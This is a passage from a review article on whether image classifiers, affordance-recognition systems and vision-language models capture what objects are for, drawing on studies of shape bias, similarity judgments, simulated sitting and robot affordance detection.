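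Many of the nouns name functional kinds, such as can openers, strainers, whistles, stretchers and hourglasses. WordNet defines a corkscrew as "a bottle opener that pulls corks". Someone checking pictures against that definition can accept both a waiter's folding corkscrew and a lever model, because they know what each does. People's knowledge of function therefore helps determine which pictures share a label.

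The training procedure receives only the result of those decisions. Each label is a position in a list, so replacing the names with numbers would produce the same network. The penalty depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label. If it gives "corkscrew" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a corkscrew, the penalty is 1.61 whether the rest of the probability goes to "can opener" or to "orangutan". The network can therefore learn about function only from what the pictures under a label have in common.

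### Labels with more than one right answer

Some distinctions between ImageNet's categories have little to do with function or appearance. For example, ImageNet has separate labels for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". If the photographs under two such labels were indistinguishable and equally numerous, no classifier could be expected to get more than half of them right. One such pair among 1,000 equally common labels would lower the highest possible accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the photographs differ slightly, training rewards the network for finding the difference, even though it has nothing to do with what the objects are for.

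Other photographs have several correct labels. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than a fifth of ImageNet's photographs contain objects from more than one of its categories, such as a monitor and a mouse on a desk. In a 2022 audit, *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the remaining mistakes of leading classifiers by hand and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. "Dough" and "bagel" are both ImageNet labels, and a photograph of a ring of uncooked dough could reasonably have either.

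A high score on ImageNet therefore shows that a network names pictures much as the labellers did, but it does not establish whether the network passes any of the four tests for representing a function.

### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues investigated which visible features networks use to reach these labels. Their cue-conflict test consists of pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used a program that transfers the style of one picture to another, and made 1,280 such pictures from 160 sources of shape and 48 sources of texture. The experimenters count how often a network answers with the category of the shape and how often with that of the texture, and discard all other answers:

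shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's shape bias on these pictures is about 0.96. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture, and for several years this was the accepted account of how they differ from people.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the style-transfer program does not cleanly separate shape from texture. Some of the textures still contain recognizable outlines, and in other pictures one cue hides the other, as when an elephant's skin makes a keyboard impossible to recognize. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in these pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement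 was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. If people cannot agree on what a texture depicts, a network's answer is poor evidence of whether the network relies on shape or texture.

The scoring has problems too. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as one that names 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also considers only a few labels. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" records "cat". When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the old pictures and the texture in 21%.

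Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories. People recognize ten of these mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement among people was 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.80 for the new textures. A network's score on a picture is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all its labels, so it gets 1/2 if the correct label comes second. On this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of the combined score of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Burgert and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by degrading one cue at a time and measuring how far a network's predictions shifted.

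These corrections refute the claim that training on ImageNet makes networks depend mainly on texture, but they do not show that networks weigh the cues as people do. The new test presents each cue in a pure form, so it measures how well a network can use each one, not which one it would follow if they conflicted. The share of 0.49 also depends on the choice of 20 categories.

Learning only from labels may still partly explain why networks differ from people. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on the same data and varied only the balance between predicting labels and modelling the images themselves. They compared the networks with people in six ways, including cue conflict, judgments of gloss and uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. Neither the network trained only to predict labels nor the one trained only to model images was the most like people in any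 comparison. Only the cue-conflict comparison used the old pictures.

Following shape as consistently as people do would not mean that a network was following function. Children with a shape bias called Gentner's jellybean machine a "jiggy" because it looked like one. A ladder that has lost four rungs keeps most of its outline. Texture is sometimes a better guide to what a thing can do, since a mop with a head of plastic bags has the right shape but soaks up nothing. The cue-conflict results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether networks respond to decisive changes. A network that could not use outlines would probably miss the gap in the ladder, but one that uses them may still treat the gap as unimportant.

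### Picking the odd one out

Researchers can use the odd-one-out task to compare more directly which objects people and networks treat as similar. A person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them which similarities matter, so they can pair the objects by use, kind or appearance.

An experimenter can compute a network's odd-one-out choices from its embeddings, without further training, by multiplying the two embeddings for each pair of pictures number by number and adding up the products. The pair with the largest total counts as the most alike, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. Suppose the totals are 3 for a folding corkscrew and a penknife, 2 for the folding corkscrew and a lever corkscrew, and 1 for the lever corkscrew and the penknife. The lever corkscrew is then the odd one out, although it does the same job as the folding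 one. The task can therefore serve as a version of the test of grouping across looks, provided that one pair of objects looks alike and a different pair shares a use.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS collection, and calculated 20 million choices for VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They looked for a small set of dimensions that would reproduce each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged whether each one concerned appearance, meaning or both.

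Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning (such as "food-related" and "technology-related"), while most of the network's concerned looks (such as "round", "green" and "stringy") or a mixture. Dimensions that seemed to match also differed on inspection. For example, the network's closest match to people's dimension for animals also gave high values to cages and mesh, which often appear in photographs of animals. When Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to see which affected the choices most, they found an even larger difference between people and the network.

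These ratings separate looks from meaning rather than looks from use. Being food-related is largely a matter of use, since things are food because people eat them, but being an animal is not. The study shows that a label-trained network relies on looks more than people do, but it does not measure how much either relies on function. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions, so their agreement does not show that they grouped the objects for the same reason.

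Other networks do better at the task. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that networks trained on ImageNet made many errors even where people's choices were very consistent. Networks trained on images with text made almost none in those cases, and the same was true of a very large network trained on JFT, Google's private collection of labelled images. Learning from labels therefore doesn't in itself prevent a network from doing well, at least when there are enough images and a wide enough range of labels.

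A network trained on category labels can capture much of how things look to people. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's descriptions of 360 photographs of rocks with the embeddings of several networks. ResNet-50's embeddings captured lightness, grain size and shininess well, but almost nothing about whether a rock was reddish or greenish. Classifiers as a group matched people's similarity judgments less well than CLIP-style networks and vision-language models did.

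The training target also matters when all else is equal. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs of scenes by similarity. They compared the arrangements with two sets of networks that had the same architecture and training pictures, one trained to predict category labels and the other to predict a language model's embeddings of captions. The caption-trained networks matched people's arrangements better, probably because a caption describes what is going on in a scene as well as what is in it, and what people do in a place strongly affects how they categorize it.

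### Training on human judgments

If labels leave a gap between networks and people, researchers can try to close it by training on people's similarity judgments. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, simulated them. They adjusted the embeddings of a large vision model to predict human odd-one-out choices on THINGS. The adjusted model was 61.7% accurate; disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. They then used it to judge sets of three ImageNet pictures and trained other networks to reproduce its judgments.

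The networks were tested on three kinds of newly collected human choices. Broad comparisons involved three very different categories, fine comparisons involved three things from the same category, and boundary comparisons tested whether a network could tell where one category ends and another begins. Guessing is right a third of the time. The ranges in the table cover several networks, only some of which were originally trained on category labels.

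| Kind of comparison | Networks before the extra training | Networks after it | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can exceed the agreement among people because their target is the majority's choice, which individuals often don't make. The lowest score on broad comparisons, 36%, came from an image classifier trained on labels. Classifiers did very well on boundaries, which their training rewards, but captured little of which categories belong together. One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it represented them as similar to other animals.

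After the training, the networks' uncertainty also matched people's hesitation more closely on broad comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly a network spread its probability over the three possible pairs, and compared this with how long people took to answer. On these comparisons, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training to between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. This is only partly relevant to the test of reporting doubt, because people were hesitating over which of three visible objects was the odd one out, not over a fact missing from the picture.

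The extra training also helped networks learn new categories from a single labelled example each in 32 of 40 comparisons. This is evidence that the training transfers to new named categories, such as pet breeds and flower types, but not that it transfers to new functions.

### Eight labels instead of a thousand

A much easier way to bring networks closer to people is to train them on fewer categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, made coarse labels from the embeddings that an existing network such as CLIP gave to ImageNet's pictures. They split the pictures into two classes at the median along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. Splitting along the next direction as well gave four classes, and n splits gave 2^n. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels.

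Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched people's similarity judgments on THINGS better than networks trained on all 1,000, even though a label carries only 3 bits (log₂ 8) with eight classes and almost 10 with 1,000. The eight-class network was closer to people than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the concepts, and it also did better than CLIP and other large pretrained models. Networks trained on coarse classes with only 10,000 pictures still matched people better than the 1,000-class network, which was trained on about a million.

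Labels derived from AlexNet, which learned from ImageNet's categories, also worked, as did eight classes made by hand. The benefit therefore does not depend on anything CLIP's labels may have carried over from text. The handmade classes combined three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Sets of at least ten labels from higher levels of WordNet's hierarchy did better than the 1,000 labels on human judgments. Classes based on raw pixel values did not produce the benefit, so the broad groups have to be meaningful.

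None of the three handmade distinctions concerns function. A corkscrew and a harmonica are both small, manufactured and found indoors, so training on these classes does not teach a network to separate them by what they do. The network can still match people's judgments well because the THINGS objects differ in broad ways, and both people and the coarsely trained networks clearly separate animals, food and vehicles. A better overall match is therefore evidence that a network groups objects that look different into broad categories such as animals and vehicles. It does not show whether the network would put two corkscrews together and leave out the penknife.

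By the same standard, the simulated human judgments have an advantage because they come from people who could use function when they chose, so they may contain some information about it. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found the largest gains on broad comparisons here too.

### Parts to hold and parts that cut

A network can learn about the parts that make an object useful by training on pictures alone. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) examined several large vision models in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*. The models included CLIP and the DINO family, and none was a classifier trained on category labels. DINO models learn from images without labels or captions. The researchers kept each model's features unchanged and trained one simple layer on top to mark the regions of tools that make actions possible. The 11,800 labelled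 images used to train this layer covered seven affordances, or possible actions.

Models that did better in earlier tests of three-dimensional perception also did better at this task. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction helped CLIP considerably but DINOv2 only a little, presumably because DINOv2's features already contained much of that information. In the newer DINOv3, parts such as handles, blades and grips stood out without any training on affordances.

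Zhang and colleagues then took the features of a mug's handle and searched other pictures for similar features. In simple scenes of ring-like shapes, all the rings matched, whatever their material or colour. In pictures of whole objects, rings that did not belong to a cup matched much less closely. DINOv3's features thus reflect both the shape of a part and the object it belongs to. This is useful for recognizing functions, since a ring on a mug is for holding it and a ring on a curtain is for hanging it. But the model might therefore overlook a ring on an unfamiliar object that would work equally well as a handle.

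An affordance involves an action as well as a shape. The researchers therefore studied Flux, a model that generates and edits images from text. They gave it instructions such as "add a hand to hold the knife" and recorded which regions of the picture it linked to the verb. For "hold" and "cut", these were mostly the places where the action occurs, even when Flux failed to draw the hand properly. The researchers combined maps of these regions with DINOv3's parts to predict where people would act on an object. Of two earlier systems trained on pictures of people using objects, one was more accurate than this method and the other was less accurate.

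These results are relevant to the test of transfer because the models had not been trained on affordance labels. They are also evidence that a network can acquire features relevant to function without functional labels. However, the transfer was to a familiar set of actions, and the simple layer learned from thousands of examples. The study does not establish whether a network trained on ImageNet's labels separates handles from blades in the same way.

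### What species names teach

A species name differs from a label like "corkscrew" because it implies facts about ancestry, habitat and behaviour that the labeller doesn't have to think about. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 taxa, the named groups that biologists use. Each image came with text giving the organism's scientific name, common name and classification from kingdom to species. The network started from a version of CLIP, and its training also included general images with captions, so the training was not purely visual. But the text paired with the organism images did not describe habitats, beaks or diets.

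The researchers then tested the unchanged network's embeddings on five tasks other than naming known species, including questions about habitat, traits and plant diseases. It averaged 57.5%, compared with 42.7% for the original CLIP, 47.3% for DINOv2 and 39.6% for a classifier trained on the labels of a larger version of ImageNet. Its embeddings placed Darwin's finches roughly in order of beak size, and separated fish that can live in fresh water from fish that cannot, more clearly than CLIP's did. The separation improved as the researchers increased the training set from one million images to 214 million.

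This is stronger evidence of transfer than the results on artifacts, because the new questions concern how organisms live. The transfer probably comes from the taxonomy in the labels. Training on these labels pulls the embeddings of related species together, and related species tend to live in similar ways, so a fish's relatives are a good guide to where it lives. The network may therefore have learned ancestry, which in turn predicts ecology. A fairer test of whether it groups species by ecology would use unrelated species that live alike and related species that live differently.

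Gu and colleagues also tried bare labels, giving each taxon only a position in a list, as ImageNet training does. On a smaller training set, this did worse on every task. The reason may be that bare labels carry no information about which species are related. But a list of 952,000 labels is also hard to train on, and the comparison cannot separate the two possible causes.

The embeddings kept information that the labels left out altogether, such as whether a bird was male or female. This is surprising, since training pulls all the pictures of a species towards the same name. The explanation lies in how the network computes its scores. The score of an embedding x for a species with prototype p is x·p. If the difference between male and female is a shift d at right angles to every prototype, then d·p = 0 for all of them, and

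(x + d)·p = x·p + d·p = x·p.

The shift does not change any score, so the penalty does not push training to remove it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's embeddings could contain information about function that is not needed to predict the labels.

With more training data, the network got better at telling juveniles from adults. It also got better at recognizing adults of a species it had learned only from pictures of juveniles, and vice versa. Young animals can look very different from their parents, so the second result bears on whether the network can group things that look different. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the original training had already given all pictures of a species the same label, regardless of the animal's age.

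## Vision systems built to recognise function

A network trained to name categories learns about function only as a by-product. Some researchers have instead trained systems to predict function directly, so that the output is "a person could sit on this" or "pour from here" rather than "chair" or "jug". Few of these systems are purely visual classifiers, since most need a three-dimensional shape, a phrase naming the task, or both as input.

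### Reasoning from shape

Stark and Bowyer (1991) wrote a program that recognized chairs without storing the shape of any chair. Many recognition programs of the time compared an object with exact geometric models, so they needed another model for each new design. Stark and Bowyer instead defined a chair by what it has to provide, following Minsky's suggestion that knowledge of function and knowledge of structure belong together. Every ordinary chair needs a surface to sit on and stable support, and some kinds also need a back or arms. The program's input was the kind of list that design software produces, giving an object's flat faces and corners in real units of length.

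The program combines five basic tests. They cover a surface's dimensions, its angle to the ground or to another surface, its distance from other surfaces, the free space around it, and the stability of the whole object. The acceptable ranges came from ergonomic research. An armchair, which may be lying in any position, goes through these steps:

1. The program lists the surfaces that are big enough to sit on but smaller than a table top. The seat, the underside of the seat and the back remain.
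2. It turns the armchair to make each of these surfaces level and measures the height. The back drops out, because nothing in the structure can hold it at sitting height.
3. It checks for room above and in front of the surface for a person's body and legs.
4. It checks that the armchair stands stably in that position. The underside of the seat drops out here.
5. It looks for an upright surface close behind the seat, and then for a pair of level surfaces at the sides. Since it finds both, it labels the object an armchair.

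To test stability, the program finds the points where the object touches the ground. The object is stable if its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by a string stretched around those points. The program then adds a sitter's weight at various places on the seat and repeats the test. Suppose a 5-kilogram stool touches the ground 20 centimetres to either side of its centre, and a 70-kilogram person sits on an overhanging edge, 25 centimetres from the centre. The combined centre of mass is 70 × 25 ÷ 75 = 23.3 centimetres from the stool's centre, beyond the points of contact, so the stool tips over.

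The researchers tested the program on 101 objects. It accepted 37 of the 38 that the objects' designers regarded as chairs, but also 17 of the 63 that they did not. One of the 17 was a trash can, which makes a good seat when turned upside down. All 17 met the requirements in some position, so the program was wrong only about what people would call them. It detects whether a person of ordinary size could sit on an object.

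This approach can group objects that look different, since the program classed very different designs together as straight-backed chairs. It also responds to changes that determine whether something is a chair, but only changes of shape, so it would reject a chair without a seat but accept one made of tissue paper. Stark (1994) addressed this weakness in *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties* by adding a second stage. After the program infers a possible function from the shape, it plans test forces to see how the object deforms.

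Transfer to new functions was harder, because a person had to write the requirements for each one. However, in *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition*, Stark and Bowyer analysed more than 250 objects and reported that a small set of basic tests was enough for a wider range of categories. The largest disagreements with people again involved objects that could serve the function in an unusual position. In *Learning function-based object classification from 3D imagery*, Pechuk, Soldea and Rivlin (2007) proposed learning the functional descriptions from examples.

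### Simulating use

The permitted heights and angles in such a program stand in for a human body. Bar-Aviv and Rivlin, in *Functional 3D Object Classification Using Simulation of Embodied Agent*, used a model body instead. The body starts in a sitting posture with its arms, legs and back stretched forward. The program moves it around the object until its seat touches a surface without passing through it, then lets it lean back and drop its arms and legs. If the final posture scores high enough, the object counts as a seat. To recognise bookshelves, the program uses a model book in place of the body. The method also worked on real chairs scanned from one side, as long as that side showed enough of their structure.

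Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011), in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, searched whole three-dimensional scenes for places where a sitting figure would fit. They measured fit by the distance between the figure and the object and by how much the two intersected, according to *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2021), a paper about robots and unfamiliar chairs. After learning from a few chairs, the system also found benches and sofas, which have a different outline but hold a person in much the same posture.

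A human figure can fit on a chair that would fall over, so Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, used a physics engine, which calculates how objects move under gravity and friction. Their program first drops the object on a flat floor in many orientations and records the positions in which it comes to rest. For each position, it drops a limp, jointed human figure onto the object 54 times, from three starting points in each of 18 directions. A drop counts as sitting if the figure ends up at a suitable height with its trunk roughly upright, its thighs roughly level and its joints bent as in normal sitting. Both thighs and the chest or head must also touch the object, so a stool doesn't count as a chair.

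The program then scores the most promising resting position by

S = N × H² ÷ (J × L).

N is the number of successful drops, H is the average sitting height, and J and L measure how far the joints and limbs departed from a model posture. The researchers squared the height because that gave better results on their 30 training chairs. On 300 test objects, the method outperformed neural networks trained on the appearance of shapes when the objects were not upright.

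A chair without a seat fails this test even though it looks like a chair. The standard collection that supplied the test objects labels as chairs one object with no seat and another with only two legs, so a program loses marks for rejecting them, even with good reason. The simulation also scales the body to the size of the object, so only the limits on sitting height could reveal that a doll's chair is too small.

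Simulating an object's use is the most direct way to pass the test of decisive changes, but each new function needs its own model body and criterion of success. Hinkle and Olson reduced that work by dropping simulated spheres onto objects and training a classifier on the results, which were informative about several affordances. The scores in these systems measure how well an object would work as a seat, not how certain the system is.

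Robotics researchers now combine simulation with vision-language models. *SIMPACT* (2025) builds a physics simulation from one photograph with depth measurements, and a vision-language model proposes actions and revises them after each simulated attempt. *A²-VLA* (2026) reconstructs recorded demonstrations of a robot using a tool, swaps in a different tool, and tests which of its parts could do the job. The parts that pass then guide the training of the robot's controller.

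### Labels for parts and tasks

Rules and simulations both need an object's three-dimensional shape, which a single ordinary photograph does not provide. Lai and colleagues add that hand-written rules were too brittle to generalize. As neural networks trained on labelled photographs became the standard method, researchers began training them on labels that describe function. In affordance detection, people mark the regions of a picture that someone could grasp, push or put things on, and a network learns to predict these labels for every pixel. AffordanceNet, a well-known example from 2018, detects objects and labels their parts at the same time.

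Even with such labels, a network may learn only what handles look like if every graspable region in its training pictures is a handle. Adding another affordance also means collecting more labels and training again.

Functional correspondence means matching points that play the same role in different objects. Training on it makes it harder for a network to rely on one characteristic look, because the objects being compared look different. The right match also depends on the task. A person holds a bottle by the neck to pound with it and by the body to pour from it, so the front of a shoe corresponds to the bottle's neck for pounding and to its body for pouring. Lai and colleagues' photographs show 20 kinds of object, five of them suited to each of ten tasks, with five points marked per task. Their network receives a photograph and a task, and training makes its features similar at points that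 play the same role in two pictures and dissimilar at other points.

In the main experiment, the network had to find the points in a new picture that matched the marked points in a training picture. An answer counted as correct if it was within 23 pixels of the place a person had marked. The network got 58.4% right, compared with 22.0% for features from a network trained on ImageNet and 15.3% for features from AffordanceNet. A second set of human answers agreed with the first 82.5% of the time. When the researchers withheld the task, the network still got about 53%, so most of the gain came from training on matched points, and knowing the task added less than six percentage points. Many tasks may share some of the same points, such as the place to hold an object.

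This is good evidence that the network can group things that look different, since it matched the head of a hammer with the sole of a shoe. The evidence of transfer is weaker, because the new pictures showed the same tasks and kinds of object as the training set. The researchers also tested five new kinds of object, including woks and letter openers, but the task there was to name the objects. With one labelled example of each, the system was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 44.7% for ImageNet features. The experiment cannot show how the network responds to changes that determine whether an object can do the task, because the researchers had removed pictures of objects with missing parts. The method also always picks the best-matching point, so it cannot indicate that a shoe without a sole has nothing to pound with.

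### An axis for each affordance

CLIP's shared space for pictures and text offers another way to compare objects by one function at a time. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, use it in a system for robots called A4D. For each affordance, such as "movable", they write one description of things that have it and another of things that lack it. CLIP's text network turns the two descriptions into embeddings, a for the affordance and b for its opposite, and the line from b to a is the axis. A picture with embedding x has the position

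λ = (x − b)·(a − b) ÷ |a − b|²

on this axis. The position is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance, and A4D's answer is yes if λ is greater than 1/2.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "movable" at (5, 3) and its opposite at (1, 0). The axis from the opposite to "movable" is (4, 3), with a squared length of 25. A shopping cart at (4, 2) differs from the opposite by (3, 2), so its position on the axis is (3 × 4 + 2 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.72, and it is classified as movable. A suitcase at (1, 6) differs from the opposite by (0, 6), which also gives 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72. A bench bolted to the ground at (2, 1) gets 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28, and is classified as not movable. The bench is much closer to the cart than the suitcase is, but position on the axis doesn't depend on differences at right angles to it, and those may be most of what makes a suitcase look unlike a cart.

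A picture lies past the midpoint exactly when its embedding is closer to a than to b. A4D is therefore a prototype model with two prototypes for each affordance, both starting as words. Siva and colleagues then adjust CLIP with labelled pictures, so that the embeddings of pictures of movable things shift towards "movable" and away from its opposite.

The table gives A4D's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects and affordances, both those that appeared in its training and those that did not. GPT-5.4 is a vision-language model from OpenAI, which has since released stronger ones.

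| Objects | Affordances | CLIP without the extra training | GPT-5.4 | A4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | 48.1% | 78.9% | 94.2% |
| new | seen | 59.4% | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| seen | new | 30.8% | 85.4% | 60.8% |
| new | new | 40.0% | 82.5% | 60.5% |

A4D transfers well to new objects and poorly to new affordances. For a new affordance, it has only an axis made from words, with no labelled pictures of that affordance to correct it. Its scores on new affordances may be even worse than they look. An older model, ViLT, got only 18.2% right on seen objects with new affordances, so reversing all its answers would have given 81.8%. This suggests most of the questions had the same correct answer. If so, a program that always gave that answer would have done far better than A4D and almost as well as GPT-5.4.

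One variant of A4D trained only CLIP's text network and left its image network unchanged. Its accuracy was 96.2% on seen objects and affordances and 84.4% on new objects with seen affordances. Training could move only the embeddings of the descriptions at the ends of each axis. These had been in the wrong places, but CLIP's image embeddings must already have contained most of the information needed to tell movable things from immovable ones.

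For the same reason, the system needs few examples to learn a new affordance. In another experiment, the researchers left out one affordance at a time, trained the system on the others, and then added labelled pictures for the missing one. Average accuracy on the missing affordance rose from about 70% with no examples to over 92% with 16. However, learning new affordances can make the system worse at recognising old ones. After three rounds of adding affordances with all the available pictures, accuracy on the original ones had fallen from 98.5% to 57.9%. The drop was much smaller with only five or ten pictures per round.

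A4D also has a way to identify uncertain cases. Siva and colleagues used a separate set of pictures to measure how often objects at each position on an axis had the affordance, and they treat that frequency as a probability. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, any probability between 10% and 90% counts as uncertain, and A4D passes the case to GPT-5.4. For new objects with seen affordances, passing fewer than 20% of the cases to GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from 86.3% to 93%. Passing 20% at random would have lowered it to about 85%, because GPT-5.4 alone did worse than A4D on such questions. The uncertain cases must therefore have included many of A4D's mistakes. However, like a classifier's probabilities, these don't show why a case is uncertain.

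The researchers did not test pairs of pictures that differ in one decisive detail, such as a cart with and without its wheels. Their instructions for automatic labelling specify that the user is a robot, such as a four-legged walking machine or an arm with a gripper, and that "graspable" means graspable by the gripper, so a robot with a different body would need new labels. The axes also stay fixed after training, so a failed attempt to push a cart doesn't change the answer about that cart.

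### Regrouping the same pictures

A4D's designers supply a name for each affordance. In *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a way of grouping pictures from examples alone. Their system, OAK, also starts from CLIP and leaves it unchanged, but adds a few trainable inputs called context tokens. These enter the image network along with the picture and change what the network responds to. Each way of grouping has its own tokens, so switching between groupings only requires swapping them.

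The main test used photographs of people, which can be grouped by action, location or mood. A picture of a child drinking in a bedroom belongs under "drinking" when grouped by action and "residential area" when grouped by location. For each grouping, OAK received 16 labelled pictures from each of half the categories, and many unlabelled pictures, and had to find the other categories itself. It classified 86.9% of pictures correctly by action, 85.9% by location and 78.4% by mood.

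A stricter measure counted a photograph as correct only if the method placed it correctly in all three groupings. On the 127 photographs with all three kinds of label, OAK scored 70.3%, compared with 52.3% for a method that clusters pictures by their visual features and 43.0% for CLIP with category names suggested by a language model. Some of the detailed results rest on very few pictures. OAK got eight of the 17 photographs that belonged to unlabelled categories in every grouping entirely right, and none of the eight that belonged to labelled categories in every grouping.

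Heat maps of the image network suggest that it responds mainly to hands when grouping by action, to faces for mood and to the whole scene for location. OAK can therefore compare the same things in different respects, which a classifier with one fixed set of distances cannot do. Goal-derived categories require this ability, but the experiments test only categories that a person can assign by looking. The paper's opening example of a goal-derived category is things to sell at a garage sale, and whether a lamp belongs in it depends on whether its owner still wants the lamp.

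### Where to touch and what will move

To open a drawer, a robot needs to find where to pull and in which direction, as well as recognise that the drawer is openable. *AFUN* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name built for this purpose. The system takes a photograph with depth measurements and a phrase naming the task. It marks the region to touch and predicts the path the object will follow afterwards, as a smooth curve in three dimensions. The region depends on the task, so the system can mark the blade of a shovel for holding earth or the handle of a hammer for using it.

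Most of AFUN consists of existing networks that the researchers left unchanged. One is a vision-language model that processes the phrase and the picture, another outlines regions, and a third extracts features from the depth measurements. The researchers trained the parts that connect these networks and predict the movement. For training data, they started with about 1.24 million clips of robots and people handling things, simulated actions and scanned rooms, and kept 59,867 examples after filtering and checking by hand. They recorded how the object moved instead of how the hand moved, because a hand also moves before it touches anything.

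The researchers scored each marked region by dividing the area shared by the predicted and correct regions by the total area the two covered. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 82 pixels would score 82 ÷ 118, or about 69%. AFUN averaged 69.3% over eight sets of test pictures, compared with 45.4% for the best earlier system. Its predicted movements were less exact. On average, they were about 10 centimetres from the true path on examples like those in training, and 25 and 35 centimetres away on two other test sets. On one of those sets, the best competing method was less than a centimetre worse, but it used AFUN's marked regions.

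A robot arm that used AFUN's predictions without further training picked up a screwdriver and took the lid off a pot in every trial, and opened a drawer and a microwave in 80% of trials. This is stronger evidence that AFUN recognises function than a correct label would be, because the predictions have to work on real objects. But the tests assume that the task is possible, so they do not show whether AFUN would detect that a drawer had lost its handle, or indicate uncertainty about a cupboard that might be locked.

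*GROW²* (2026) describes a system that selects both a tool for a task and the part of the tool to use. The researchers tested it on 100 simulated tabletop scenes, each with a target object and three to five possible tools. This is closer to Barsalou's categories, because the task determines which of the objects belong together. But every scene included at least one tool that could do the job, so the system never had to answer "none of these".

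AFUN still has difficulty with unfamiliar movements. It fails on spray bottles and sun visors, which the researchers attribute to a lack of similar training examples. Even if AFUN predicted the movement of a spray bottle's trigger correctly, the curve would not describe the water leaving the nozzle. *EgoFun3D* (2026), which models objects from first-person videos, uses templates that link the part a person acts on to the part where the effect occurs. Each template specifies what changes, such as light, temperature or liquid flow, and how the change depends on the action. An ordinary light switch, for instance, has two states, while a dimmer changes the light gradually.

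## Functional knowledge in vision-language models

A4D and AFUN learned about function from examples researchers had prepared for that purpose, whereas a vision-language model gets much of its information about function from ordinary text. Manuals explain how to descale a coffee machine, local histories record that the tower at Collioure began as a lighthouse, and repair guides list what goes wrong with boilers. Photographs of these objects show little of this information.

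A vision-language model could answer a question about function in two ways. Shown a kitchen knife and asked whether it would cut string, the model could recognise a knife and recall that knives cut, or it could infer from the thin, hard edge that the object would cut, whatever it is called. Both methods give the same answer for an ordinary knife, but they differ for some other objects. Recall alone would class a stage prop with a rubber blade as a cutter, and it would probably miss that the lid of a tin can could cut. Functional fixedness in people is a case of recall interfering with inference from an object's physical properties.

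Recalling what an object is used for is often appropriate. Nothing about the outside of a microwave oven shows that it heats food, so a model that knows this must have learned it elsewhere. It is harder to determine whether models can also infer an object's use from its properties when they have nothing to recall, or when what they recall is wrong.

### Stories about changed things

Early evidence came from text-only language models. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave transformation stories to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They first used stories from published experiments and compared the models' answers with those of most people. GPT-3 agreed with people 75% of the time on Rose and Nichols's 2019 stories and 63% on their 2020 stories, but only 49% on Keil's. It mostly did well when a story mentioned what the thing was for or what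 it was made of.

The researchers then wrote new stories about 12 things, including a chicken, a worm, a bed and lightning. They prompted GPT-3 ten times for what each was for and kept the most frequent answer, which for a chicken was producing eggs. In one story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterwards it still looks like a chicken, but it no longer produces eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. GPT-3 had to classify the result as a chicken or a worm.

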